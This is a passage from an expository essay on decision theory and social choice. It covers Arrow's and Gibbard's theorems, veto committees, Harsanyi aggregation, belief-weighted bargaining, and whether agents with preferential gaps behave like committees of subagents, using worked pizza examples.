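With at least three options and a finite number of subagents, at least two, no rule satisfies all five. (The fourth condition is different from the independence axiom of expected utility, which is about mixing gambles.)

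A rule that satisfies the other four conditions and compares every pair of options must violate transitivity for some combination of rankings. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that the resulting preferences can form a cycle through every option. Only one step in such a cycle has to be a strict preference, and the rest may be ties, so a trader couldn't necessarily charge for each step.

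The rules in the worked examples avoid Arrow's theorem in different ways. Majority voting does not guarantee transitivity, and unanimity does not guarantee completeness. A weighted sum uses the sizes of the subagents' utilities, whereas the rules covered by Arrow's theorem use only the subagents' rankings. One-sided retaliation produced a total order, but only for two particular subagents and a pizza whose toppings could be scraped off.

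That last case shows how much Arrow's theorem depends on unrestricted domain. The theorem guarantees only that at least one combination of rankings causes trouble. If the preferences of a mind's subagents never change, it may never encounter such a combination. The theorem matters more if those preferences change, or if somebody has to choose the aggregation rule before knowing them.

### Vetoes under weaker demands

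Arrow's social ordering condition is demanding because it requires indifference to be transitive. A coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar fails it, because they are indifferent between cups that differ by one grain but not between cups that differ by many. A natural weaker condition requires only that the whole's strict preferences be transitive, and counts every other pair as a tie.

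This doesn't help much. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper first written in 1969, proves that any rule that meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". The name comes from the old Polish parliament, where any member could block a measure. There is a unique group of subagents, the oligarchs, with two powers:

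- If all the oligarchs strictly prefer X to Y, so does the whole.
- If any oligarch strictly prefers Y to X, the whole does not strictly prefer X to Y.

Subagents outside the oligarchy matter only when some of its members are indifferent. An oligarchy with one member is a dictatorship, and one that includes every subagent gives each of them a veto.

The conclusion also holds if we call the unranked pairs ties. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) includes a version of the result for preferences that may leave some pairs unranked. If there are at least four options, then transitivity, weak Pareto and a weakened independence condition still imply that there is a group of subagents who each hold a veto.

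Transitive strict preferences do have one advantage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Charles Plott. If a whole with such preferences divides its options into smaller sets, keeps the best from each, and then chooses again among those, it ends up with the same set of best options however it divided them. For example, the two pizza subagents with vetoes always reduce cheese, pepperoni and mushroom to pepperoni and mushroom. Their choice is path-dependent only in that they then keep whichever of those two they get first.

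We could also ask only for acyclic preferences, which is enough to stop a trader from selling the same swaps forever. Vetoes are still hard to avoid. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that some subagent must have a veto if there are at least three options and four subagents, and the rule satisfies:

- acyclicity, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives
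- positive responsiveness, which means that if the whole is indifferent between X and Y, a single subagent's shift towards X makes it prefer X.

Requiring four votes out of five prevents cycles among four options without giving any subagent a veto, but this rule isn't positively responsive. If two subagents prefer X and three prefer Y, the whole has no preference, and it still has none if one of the three switches to X. Duggan (2016), in *Limits of acyclic voting*, shows that an acyclic rule gives some subagent a veto even if it is much less responsive than this condition requires. The result holds if a tie breaks when about a third of the subagents reverse their preference in the same direction. With many options, it can hold even if breaking a tie takes all but two of the subagents.

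Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, replace responsiveness with neutrality and monotonicity. Neutrality means that the rule treats all options alike. Monotonicity means that if the whole prefers X to Y, it still does after some subagents move X up relative to Y. By their theorem, as stated in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), some subagent has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as subagents and the rule is acyclic and satisfies unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives, neutrality and monotonicity.

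The quota result gives a short proof:

1. Suppose nobody has a veto. Then for each subagent there is a case where the whole prefers some X to some Y although that subagent strictly prefers Y.
2. By monotonicity, the whole would still prefer X if all the other subagents did.
3. By neutrality and independence, the same is true of any other pair of options. So any n − 1 subagents can make any change.
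4. A quota of n − 1 is unsafe once there are n options, so the rule produces a cycle for some rankings.

Without neutrality, a rule could give different subagents vetoes over different pairs of options, as when each member of a household has the final say about their own room. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, show that there is a limit to how widely this can spread power. If an acyclic rule meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and there are more options than subagents, then some subagent can veto at least a certain share of the pairs. That minimum share approaches 100% as the number of options grows without limit.

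All the results in this table assume unrestricted domain and independence of irrelevant alternatives:

| Whole's preferences | Further conditions | Who must hold power | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Weak Pareto, at least three options | A dictator | Arrow |
| Strict preferences transitive, other pairs tied | Weak Pareto, at least three options | A group whose members each have a veto | Gibbard |
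| Acyclic | Weak Pareto, positive responsiveness, at least three options and four subagents | At least one subagent with a veto | Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein |
| Acyclic | Neutrality, monotonicity, at least as many options as subagents | At least one subagent with a veto | Blau and Deb |
| Acyclic | Weak Pareto, more options than subagents | A subagent with a veto over many pairs | Blair and Pollak |

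Aggregation rules trade off completeness, acyclicity and the spread of power. A dictator's preferences are complete and acyclic, but nobody else has any power. Majority voting spreads power and ranks almost every pair, but it can produce cycles. Giving several subagents vetoes spreads power without producing cycles, but each extra veto leaves more pairs unranked. If three subagents rank the options at random, a dictator ranks every pair. On average, a rule that requires agreement between one particular subagent and at least one of the other two ranks three-quarters of pairs, and unanimity ranks a quarter.

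These theorems partly answer the objection that Wentworth got his results by choosing unanimity. If a rule must work for any rankings and use only those rankings, avoiding cycles generally requires that somebody have a veto, though not that everybody does.

### Weighted sums under risk

Subagents that maximise expected utility have preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. This extra information makes another kind of theorem possible. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the whole must maximise a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities,

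U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

if three conditions hold. Every subagent maximises expected utility, the whole does too, and the whole satisfies the Pareto condition. Here the Pareto condition means that if every subagent considers one gamble at least as good as another, so does the whole.

The pizzas show why the utilities have to be added. Compare two coin flips. One gives either the pizza with both toppings or plain cheese, and the other gives either pepperoni or mushroom. Each subagent has a 1/2 chance of its topping either way, so both are indifferent. By the Pareto condition the whole must be indifferent too:

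½U(both) + ½U(cheese) = ½U(pepperoni) + ½U(mushroom).

If we set U(cheese) to 0, the value of the pizza with both toppings equals the value of pepperoni plus the value of mushroom. The weights are the values the whole gives to each topping alone. The total order from one-sided retaliation, which no weighted sum could produce, can't satisfy this equation.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole maximises expected utility, and therefore that its preferences are complete. It gives no reason why a committee with vetoes should develop complete preferences. It also assumes that the subagents agree about probabilities, and it doesn't specify what their weights should be.

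*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) drops completeness. If the whole's preferences are still transitive and satisfy the other expected-utility axioms, along with the Pareto condition and a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, there is a set of allowed weightings instead of a single one. The whole prefers one gamble to another only if the first has a higher weighted sum under every allowed weighting.

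Suppose the weight on mushroom can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and pepperoni gets the rest. The whole has a gap between a guaranteed pepperoni pizza and a guaranteed mushroom one, because the extreme weights rank them differently. But it prefers a guaranteed mushroom pizza to a 60% chance of pepperoni and a 40% chance of plain cheese, because even at the lowest mushroom weight, the mushroom pizza scores 0.4 and the gamble scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Under unanimity, the pepperoni subagent would have vetoed that choice. The gaps shrink as the range of weights narrows from unanimity, which allows every weight from 0 to 1, to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which allows only one.

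The subagents' own preferences may also be incomplete. Danan proves that no rule can then always give the whole complete expected-utility preferences while meeting the Pareto and independence conditions, unless the whole is indifferent between everything. If a subagent can't decide between X and Y because its reasons for each are equally strong, the rule must treat X and Y alike, so a complete whole has to be indifferent. If the subagent then loses its reasons for Y, it clearly prefers X, but the conditions imply that narrowing its uncertainty in this way can't overturn the whole's indifference. The same argument applies to every pair.

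This impossibility applies to a rule that must handle many combinations of preferences. In a 2015 paper with Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, Danan found that a weighted sum is still possible for one fixed combination, although the weights are even harder to identify than in Harsanyi's theorem.

The whole can also keep completeness and give up the independence axiom by valuing each option at the weights least favourable to it. If the weight on the mushroom subagent can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, pepperoni and mushroom are each worth 0.4. A coin flip between them is worth 0.5 whatever the weights, because each subagent has a 1/2 chance of getting its preferred pizza. The whole therefore prefers the coin flip to either pizza, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

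### Subagents with different beliefs

Subagents may disagree about what will happen as well as what they want. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that fixed weights no longer suffice when subagents' beliefs differ. They ask which plans are Pareto-optimal when each party judges the plans by its own beliefs. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for another.

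In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour itself. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always splits the cake, each gets only 20. A robot with fixed weights can't give both 27. It splits the cake when the weights are fairly equal and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

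Their general theorem is that, under a Pareto-optimal plan, each party's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the agent has since observed:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability given to the observations.

The plan therefore works like a bet, in which a party gains influence when its predictions come true. If the parties all have the same beliefs, they give the observations the same probability, so the weights never change and the plan follows Harsanyi's formula.

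Suppose the pizza subagents order once on each of two evenings, after seeing the weather. The pepperoni subagent thinks each evening has an 80% chance of rain, and the mushroom subagent thinks 20%. Both treat the evenings as independent and start with equal weights. As with the cake, each values a whole pizza with its own topping at 30, half a pizza with that topping at 20, and none at 0. The weighted sum is then highest for a whole pepperoni pizza when the pepperoni subagent's weight is above 2/3, and for a whole mushroom pizza when that weight is below 1/3.

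| Weather so far | Probability given by pepperoni subagent | Probability given by mushroom subagent | Pepperoni subagent's weight | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Pepperoni |
| Dry | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Mushroom |
| Rain, then rain | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | Pepperoni |
| One of each | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 | Half and half |
| Dry, then dry | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.06 | Mushroom |

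The pepperoni subagent expects, by its own beliefs, 0.8 × 30 = 24 on the first evening and 0.64 × 30 + 0.32 × 20 = 25.6 on the second, where 0.32 is the chance of one rainy and one dry evening in either order. Its total is 49.6, and by symmetry the mushroom subagent expects the same. If they split every pizza, each would get 40.

The subagents can't both be right about the weather, and the one that is wrong will probably regret the deal. After two rainy evenings, the mushroom subagent has had no mushrooms and has almost no influence left. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract works only if the parties stay willing to honor it after the bets are settled. They also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs in advance and still disagrees.

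Power shifts between subagents in the weather example, as it did with state-dependent dominance. There, whichever subagent lacked its topping took control, so every swap gave power to the subagent that wanted to reverse it, and a trader could sell the same two pizzas over and over. In the weather example, swapping pizzas doesn't affect the weights. After any given weather, the whole agent ranks all its options by a single weighted sum, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

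The subagents chose the whole plan in advance, allowing for the weights to change from one evening to the next. Suppose that under some plan they paid a trader for swaps as the weights changed, but always returned to the original pizza with nothing eaten in between. Whatever the weather, this would leave at least one subagent poorer and neither better off than refusing every swap, so the plan wouldn't be Pareto-optimal.

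## Theorems from behaviour back to subagents

The theorems above derive a system's behaviour from its subagents and their aggregation rule. An observer usually has the reverse problem, because they can see which swaps a system accepts but not what happens inside it. Wentworth addresses this problem by claiming that any preferences without cycles match those of some committee with vetoes, which is true for any system with finitely many states.

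### Building the committee

Wentworth counts any chain of arrows as a preference. An agent that would swap cheese for pepperoni, and pepperoni for both toppings, therefore prefers both toppings to cheese. With this convention, we can build a committee from any graph that has no cycles but leaves some options unranked:

1. Pick two unranked options, X and Y. No chain of arrows joins them, so adding an arrow between them in either direction creates no cycle.
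2. Add an arrow from X to Y, and list all the options in an order that fits every arrow. This gives a complete ranking with Y above X. Then do the same with an arrow from Y to X.
3. Make each of the two rankings a subagent, and repeat for every other unranked pair.

Every subagent approves a swap from one option to another if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two options in either direction, at least one subagent vetoes the swap in each direction.

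With the four pizzas and the unanimity rule, the only unranked pair is pepperoni and mushroom, so the committee has two members. Their rankings, from worst to best, are:

- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

Both new subagents differ from the original ones. They like both toppings and disagree only about which matters more, whereas the original pepperoni subagent didn't care about mushrooms. Yet the two committees accept and refuse exactly the same swaps, so nobody could tell them apart by offering them swaps.

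Counting a chain of swaps as a preference hides one kind of behaviour. In an earlier example, a group in which one subagent had a veto would swap capers for basil and basil for anchovies, but would not swap capers directly for anchovies. No unanimous committee does this, because unanimous preferences are always transitive. Wentworth's committee correctly predicts where a series of swaps can lead, but may be wrong about a single direct offer.

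The committee also keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. Economists have also studied this interpretation of a missing preference. The survey *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) mentions a 2005 model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok in which an agent sticks with the status quo when it can't compare its options.

### How many subagents a graph needs

The method above often produces more subagents than necessary. The minimum number is the order dimension of the graph, which is 1 for a total order and 2 for the four pizzas.

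A third topping raises it to 3. Suppose an agent accepts a new pizza only if it keeps every topping on the present one, and consider the six pizzas with one or two toppings out of pepperoni (P), mushroom (M) and olives (O). The agent would swap P for PM or PO, but not for M, O or MO. This committee has the same preferences:

| Subagent | Ranking, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| First | M, O, MO, P, PM, PO |
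| Second | P, O, PO, M, PM, MO |
| Third | P, M, PM, O, PO, MO |

Two subagents would be too few, because the swaps from P to MO, from M to PO, and from O to PM each need a veto, and no subagent can veto two of them. For example, a subagent that vetoed the first two would rank P above MO and M above PO. But the whole accepts the swaps from M to MO and from P to PO, so the subagent must also rank MO above M and PO above P, which makes its ranking a cycle.

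The same reasoning shows that k toppings require k subagents. Since k toppings make 2ᵏ different pizzas, the number of subagents grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Other graphs need far more subagents for the same number of options. Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that N options never require more than N/2 subagents when N is at least four. The pizzas with exactly one topping and those with all but one together reach this limit, because k toppings give 2k such pizzas, which still need k subagents.

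One of Wentworth's readers thought this could be a serious problem for the subagent model. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of its parts. If the order dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of states, a world of 300 on-off switches needs about 300 subagents. If the order dimension is half the number of states, the same world needs 2²⁹⁹ subagents, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Another reader replied that people's preferences are not a random sample of all possible preferences. People care about a limited number of features of the world, and a small change in the world usually makes only a small difference to them. The committee model is useful only if preferences have some such structure, which the representation theorem doesn't guarantee.

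### Expected utility without completeness

A committee's preferences over gambles reveal more about it than its preferences over sure outcomes. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic theory of expected utility for agents with incomplete preferences. He accepted that people violate all the axioms, but found completeness hard to defend even as an ideal. In his theory, if an agent prefers one gamble to another, the first has higher expected utility, but higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. One of his theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964), a correction with the same title, showed that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

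A set of utility functions can capture the preferences exactly. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that if an agent satisfies the other expected-utility axioms, with continuity in a slightly stronger form, there is a set U of utility functions such that

the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every utility function in U.

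This is a committee with vetoes whose members all maximise expected utility. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones, but in more general settings the committee may not exist. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that the usual continuity axiom is enough for the committee to exist when the space of gambles has countably many dimensions, but not always when it has uncountably many.

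Gambles can distinguish the two pizza committees. Give the members of the second committee these utilities:

| Pizza | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Each committee can now trade its pepperoni pizza for a gamble with a 70% chance of both toppings and a 30% chance of plain cheese. The original pepperoni subagent vetoes the trade because it already has its topping and might lose it. Both members of the second committee value the gamble at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is more than either gets from pepperoni, so they accept.

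Dubra and colleagues also prove that the set of utility functions is unique in a certain sense. Adding a member whose utility is a weighted sum of the others' still doesn't change the committee's choices, because such a member never vetoes a swap that the rest accept. For example, the first member in the table values each pizza at the original pepperoni subagent's utility plus twice the mushroom subagent's. If both members in the table joined the original committee, the four members would make the same choices as the original two. An observer can therefore infer the most extreme members from choices among gambles, but not the total number of members.

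There may even be infinitely many extreme members. With four outcomes, we can rescale utility functions so that one outcome, say the worst, is always worth 0, and picture each function as a direction in three-dimensional space. A committee with finitely many members then corresponds to a cone with flat sides, but the preferences may correspond to a round cone, which has infinitely many edges. So Wentworth's claim that finitely many states need only finitely many subagents fails once gambles between those states count as options.

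Vetoes appear in these theorems because the preferences are transitive. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, drop that assumption as well and find that a committee still exists, but with different powers. Its members form coalitions, and a coalition blocks a gamble in favour of another if all its members strictly prefer the other. The agent weakly prefers p to q if no coalition blocks p in favour of q. Each further axiom restricts the coalitions:

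| Axioms in addition to independence | Coalitions that can block |
|---|---|
| None | Any set of coalitions |
| Continuity and transitivity | Each member alone |
| Continuity and completeness | Any two coalitions share a member |
| Continuity, completeness and acyclicity | All coalitions share a member |
| Continuity, completeness and transitivity | One coalition, with one member |

Majority voting among three subagents fits the third row, since any two of them can block and any two pairs share a member. The fourth row resembles the earlier theorems about vetoes. Those assumed a rule that works for all rankings and showed that somebody has a veto, whereas Hara and colleagues start with the preferences of a single agent and reach a similar structure. Their theorem also means that cyclic preferences are evidence only against a committee in which at least one member can veto every change, not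 against subagents in general.

### Markets and the representative agent

Wentworth's main example of a committee that nobody designed is a market. Suppose Ann owns eight apples and Bob owns eight oranges. Ann always eats three apples with each orange and has no use for any left over. Bob always eats three oranges with each apple. A wholesaler will buy or sell any amount at posted prices, and Ann and Bob choose what to hold:

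| Prices | Ann | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple $1, orange $1 | 6 apples, 2 oranges | 2 apples, 6 oranges | 8 apples, 8 oranges |
| Apple $5, orange $1 | 7.5 apples, 2.5 oranges | 1 apple, 3 oranges | 8.5 apples, 5.5 oranges |

No single shopper who has a utility function and always wants more fruit would choose these totals. At the first prices, the shopper spends $16 on eight of each fruit when 8.5 apples and 5.5 oranges would have cost only $14, so the shopper must prefer eight of each. At the second prices both baskets cost $48, yet the shopper picks the 8.5 apples and 5.5 oranges. Ann and Bob together demand more apples when apples become more expensive, because the higher price makes Ann richer and she spends most of her money on apples.

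The distribution of wealth is the market's hidden state. Suppose Ann and Bob trade when apples cost $5, and the price then falls to $1. Both have fruit in their preferred ratio, so neither wants to trade again, and together they keep 8.5 apples and 5.5 oranges. If they had traded only at the lower price, together they would hold eight of each. The market's holdings depend on its history even though its members' tastes never changed. Ann is better off in the first case and Bob in the second, so one of them would veto a switch from either outcome to the other.

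In economics, a representative agent is a single imaginary consumer who would buy whatever the whole market buys. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that market demand can look almost nothing like such a consumer's demand. Their result covers any continuous function that gives the market's net purchases of each good at each set of prices, provided that only relative prices matter and the total value of purchases equals the total value of sales. For any such function, some group of ordinary utility-maximising consumers, with no more members than there are goods, would produce exactly that function as long as no price gets too close to zero.

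These theorems let the theorist choose the consumers' tastes and possessions, so they don't show that any particular market lacks a representative agent. If Ann and Bob both ate apples and oranges in the same fixed ratio, their joint purchases would depend only on their total wealth, and one consumer could represent them. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin also showed in 1996 that if an economist can see people's incomes as well as prices and total resources, the data can contradict the theory that everyone maximises utility.

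Wentworth's claim also differs from the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu results, which describe how demand responds to prices. He claimed that a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth. The informal argument is simple, but two of his readers searched the economics literature for a proof and found none general enough. He also noted exceptions, such as a market whose traders all have logarithmic utility. Their shares of the wealth can be treated as probabilities, so the market behaves like one agent that updates its beliefs. Traders whose predictions come true gain wealth, much as the pizza subagents gained weight by predicting the weather.

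### Explaining any behaviour with a free choice of rule

The reader who suspected that subagents could produce almost any preference graph was nearly right. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs of options, given enough voters. Suppose the group should prefer X to Y. Add two voters with these rankings, from best to worst, where Z₁ to Zₖ are all the other options:

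- X, Y, Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₖ
- Zₖ, …, Z₂, Z₁, X, Y

Both voters prefer X to Y, and they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Repeating this for each pair that needs a preference produces the whole pattern, including any cycles. With m options, this method needs at most m(m − 1) voters, or 90 for ten options. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that m + 2 voters are enough.

Majority voting can't produce the two-way cycle between pepperoni and mushroom that the shifting-power rule produced, because a majority can't prefer each topping to the other in the same vote.

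An observer can learn more from choices made from larger menus (sets of available options). A choice function specifies which option an agent picks from every possible menu. An agent with a single ranking never shows a reversal, which is picking an option from a large menu but rejecting it from a smaller menu that still includes it. People do show reversals, so one might expect a theory of subagents to rule out at least some of them.

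Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that if subagents can interact in any way, then for every choice function there is a game between them that produces it. The players in these games have ordinary rankings of the options and take turns, and each foresees what the later players will do. When an option is unavailable, the branches that lead only to it disappear.

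Consider someone who picks anchovies over basil, anchovies over capers and basil over capers, yet picks capers when all three are available. Two subagents are enough to explain this. The first ranks anchovies above capers and capers above basil, and the second has the reverse ranking. They play the following game:

1. The first subagent chooses plan 1 or plan 2.
2. Under plan 1, the second subagent picks anchovies or basil.
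3. Under plan 2, the second subagent can let the first pick anchovies or basil, or it can pick anchovies or capers itself.

| Available | Result of plan 1 | Result of plan 2 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies, basil, capers | Basil | Capers | Capers |
| Anchovies, basil | Basil | Anchovies | Anchovies |
| Anchovies, capers | Anchovies | Capers | Anchovies |
| Basil, capers | Basil | Basil | Basil |

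When all the toppings are available, the second subagent knows that the first would pick anchovies, so under plan 2 it picks capers itself. The first subagent prefers capers to the basil it would get under plan 1. The two subagents have opposite tastes and end up with capers as a compromise, although capers are never chosen when only one other topping is available.

The general proof adds exceptions a few at a time. Suppose a choice function departs from some ranking on several menus. Bossert and Sprumont take two of those menus and consider two simpler choice functions, each of which removes one of the two exceptions. If a game exists for each simpler function, a new player who moves first can choose between the games, with a ranking that restores both exceptions. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to choices with ties,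 and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to random choices.

The result depends on being free to choose the game. Bossert and Sprumont cite a 2007 paper by Yongsheng Xu and Lin Zhou in which each option can appear at only one end point of the game. Under that restriction, some choice functions become impossible. The game above would not be allowed, because anchovies appear at three of its end points.

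### Limits from the number of subagents and the rule

A subagent model can also use a much simpler rule, in which a single subagent decides each menu, though different menus can have different deciders. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, count the fewest rankings needed to explain a choice function under this rule. In one of their examples, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for the rest.

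With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option the agent does not pick from the full menu, and give every other option a subagent that ranks it first and b second. If the agent picks an option other than b from a menu, that option's subagent would pick it too. If the agent picks b, the menu can't be the full one, so some other option is missing, and that option's subagent would pick b.

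An explanation of this sort is empty, because it adds a subagent for nearly every possible choice. But Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options N grows, the proportion of choice functions that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. A model with only two subagents, each deciding some of the menus, therefore excludes almost all possible behaviour when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by how few rankings it uses.

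The number of rankings needed to explain a behaviour depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the behaviour. Explaining someone who always buys the second-cheapest of N wines takes log₂N rankings, rounded up, or three for a list of eight. Explaining a voter who always picks the middle of N candidates on a left–right scale takes more than N − 6√N rankings, or over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. Yet two subagents with opposite rankings can produce the same votes by bargaining. *Reason-based choice*, by de Clippel and Eliaz, models two subagents who judge each option by the lower of its positions in their two rankings and choose the option for which that position is highest. If one subagent prefers candidates further left and the other prefers candidates further right, they choose the middle candidate.

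Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine, a multi-self model typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is also limited. Their result concerns rules in which an option's score depends on what else is on the menu. A fixed weighted sum is an exception because it gives each option the same score whatever else is available, so it never produces a reversal.

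For example, suppose a rule gives each subagent a weight equal to the difference between its best and worst utilities on the menu:

| Option | First subagent's utility | Second subagent's utility | Score from A and B | Score from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3×3 + 2×3 = 15 | 3×3 + 5×3 = 24 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3×0 + 2×5 = 10 | 3×0 + 5×5 = 25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | not available | 3×1 + 5×0 = 3 |

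The whole picks A when C is unavailable and B when C is available. C never wins, but its availability raises the second subagent's weight from 2 to 5. The rule is fully specified, and two subagents are enough to produce this reversal. More subagents can produce more complicated patterns.

Ambrus and Rozen show that the number of reversals a rule is guaranteed to explain rises in proportion to the number of selves. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, use the same construction to predict what people click on when shopping online. In their version, ℓ selves are guaranteed to handle up to (ℓ − 1)/5 groups of exceptional menus separately, so 21 selves can handle four groups. Fewer selves may be enough in a particular case. But ten options make 1,013 menus with at least two options, so guaranteeing coverage of every possible pattern could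 require thousands of selves.

With two selves and a simple rule, the model makes predictions that can fail. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, study rules that assign each menu to one of two selves. If the choices from two menus form a reversal, the menus must belong to different selves, because no single ranking produces both choices. Suppose someone chooses as follows:

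- anchovies from a menu of anchovies, basil and capers
- basil when the menu also includes dill
- capers when it also includes eggplant

Any two of these choices form a reversal, so each menu needs a different self, and two selves can't explain all the choices.

Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also derive exact tests for particular rules. If one self handles small menus and the other handles larger ones, as when a parent leaves only minor decisions to a child, then control can change at most once as options are added one at a time. Choices can sometimes also reveal the selves' rankings. If one self decides every two-option menu, those choices reveal its whole ranking. The other self's ranking is revealed only to the extent that choices from larger menus contradict the first self's ranking.

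### Constraining behaviour or describing the inside

Another reader raised the general worry in a comment on Wentworth's post that if everything can be said to have a utility function, talk of utility functions isn't very useful. A theorem that represents systems as committees might be empty in the same way. People who believe the mind has parts also seem to mean more than that its preferences are incomplete and acyclic.

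Wentworth replied by comparing preferences to an electric field. Moving an electron between two points in a static field takes the same energy by every route, so a round trip takes no net energy. A field with this property is called conservative, and most mathematically possible fields lack it. An agent that makes small trades needs preferences with the same property to avoid losing money on a round trip.

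Suppose an agent will always buy or sell an apple for $1, and values an orange at $1 if it has an apple and at nothing otherwise. A trader sells it an apple for $1 and an orange for $1, buys back the apple for $1, and takes the now worthless orange for free. The agent has the same fruit as before and one dollar less. If it had instead valued an apple at $2 when it had an orange, its prices would fit a single utility function, and it would have demanded $2 for the apple and lost nothing.

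Acyclicity is a strong constraint. If we decided an agent's preference between each pair of ten options by tossing a coin, the chance of no cycle would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. However, the constraint depends on fixing the list of states in advance, because any behaviour fits some committee once each state includes the agent's full history. Wentworth's reply therefore answers the objection that the theory is empty for unanimous committees with a definite, finite set of states. It doesn't help a theory that leaves the rule or the states open.

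The reply also concerns only behaviour, but Wentworth suggested why subagents might exist inside a system. Evolution changes a creature a little at a time. If the creature consists of subagents with vetoes, a small change to what one of them wants still leaves the creature's preferences free of cycles. A creature built in some other way might avoid cycles by luck, but most small changes would introduce them. He conjectured that a creature will seldom evolve to behave like a committee unless it contains parts that act as the members.

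A simple case supports the first half of this argument. Suppose a creature stores its preference between each pair of ten options separately, and all 45 preferences form a ranking. Reversing one preference creates a cycle unless the two options are next to each other in the ranking. Only nine pairs are, so four out of five such mutations are harmful. If the creature instead stores a score for each option, any change to the scores still produces a ranking.

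But a creature with a single set of scores has the same protection as a committee. The argument favours scoring options over storing separate reactions to them, but gives no reason to expect several sets of scores. Mutation can also change a committee's rule. If it replaced vetoes with majority voting, cycles could appear even with every subagent's ranking unchanged.

The theorems therefore support a descriptive reading of subagents, in which a system accepts and refuses the same swaps as some committee would. On a mechanistic reading, the system contains parts with their own rankings. Wentworth's post moves from the descriptive reading to the mechanistic one when it presents the representation as a basis for theories of the human mind. One test he suggested for this stronger claim was to examine a complete map of the connections in a human brain and see whether it contains one optimiser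 or several that negotiate. He also expected each part of the mind to hold a veto mainly over decisions that affect what it cares about, which he thought would fit people's reluctance to trade off sacred values.

The agent that wouldn't give up any topping shows how the two readings differ. Its behaviour could come from a committee of three or from a one-line program that checks whether every current topping is on the new pizza. No series of offers would distinguish them. Someone who could interfere with the system might tell them apart by disabling the committee member that puts pepperoni first. The other two would then swap a pepperoni pizza for one with mushrooms and olives. The program has no separate part whose removal would have this effect.

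A system may also have gaps in its preferences because it lacks the information or time to compare two options. A committee model still describes which swaps the system refuses, but other facts about committees need not apply to it. For example, subagents might agree to give up some of their vetoes in exchange for others, but a system that has simply run out of time has no members to make such a deal.

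## Decision-tree arguments: can a committee with vetoes be exploited?

An agent with preferential gaps and no cycles in its preferences reaches the same outcomes as some committee with vetoes. Philosophers test what the agent might lose because of its gaps by using decision trees, which show every offer an agent could face and where each answer leads. They usually assume that the agent knows the whole tree in advance, because losing to a trader who knew more would not show that its preferences were at fault.

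### Two trees

Suppose the two pizza subagents have a pepperoni pizza and a trader has planned two offers. If they refuse the first, the trading ends. The debate mostly concerns two trees:

- Single-souring: swap pepperoni for mushroom, then mushroom for pepperoni less a cent.
- Single-sweetening: swap pepperoni for mushroom, then mushroom for pepperoni plus a cent.

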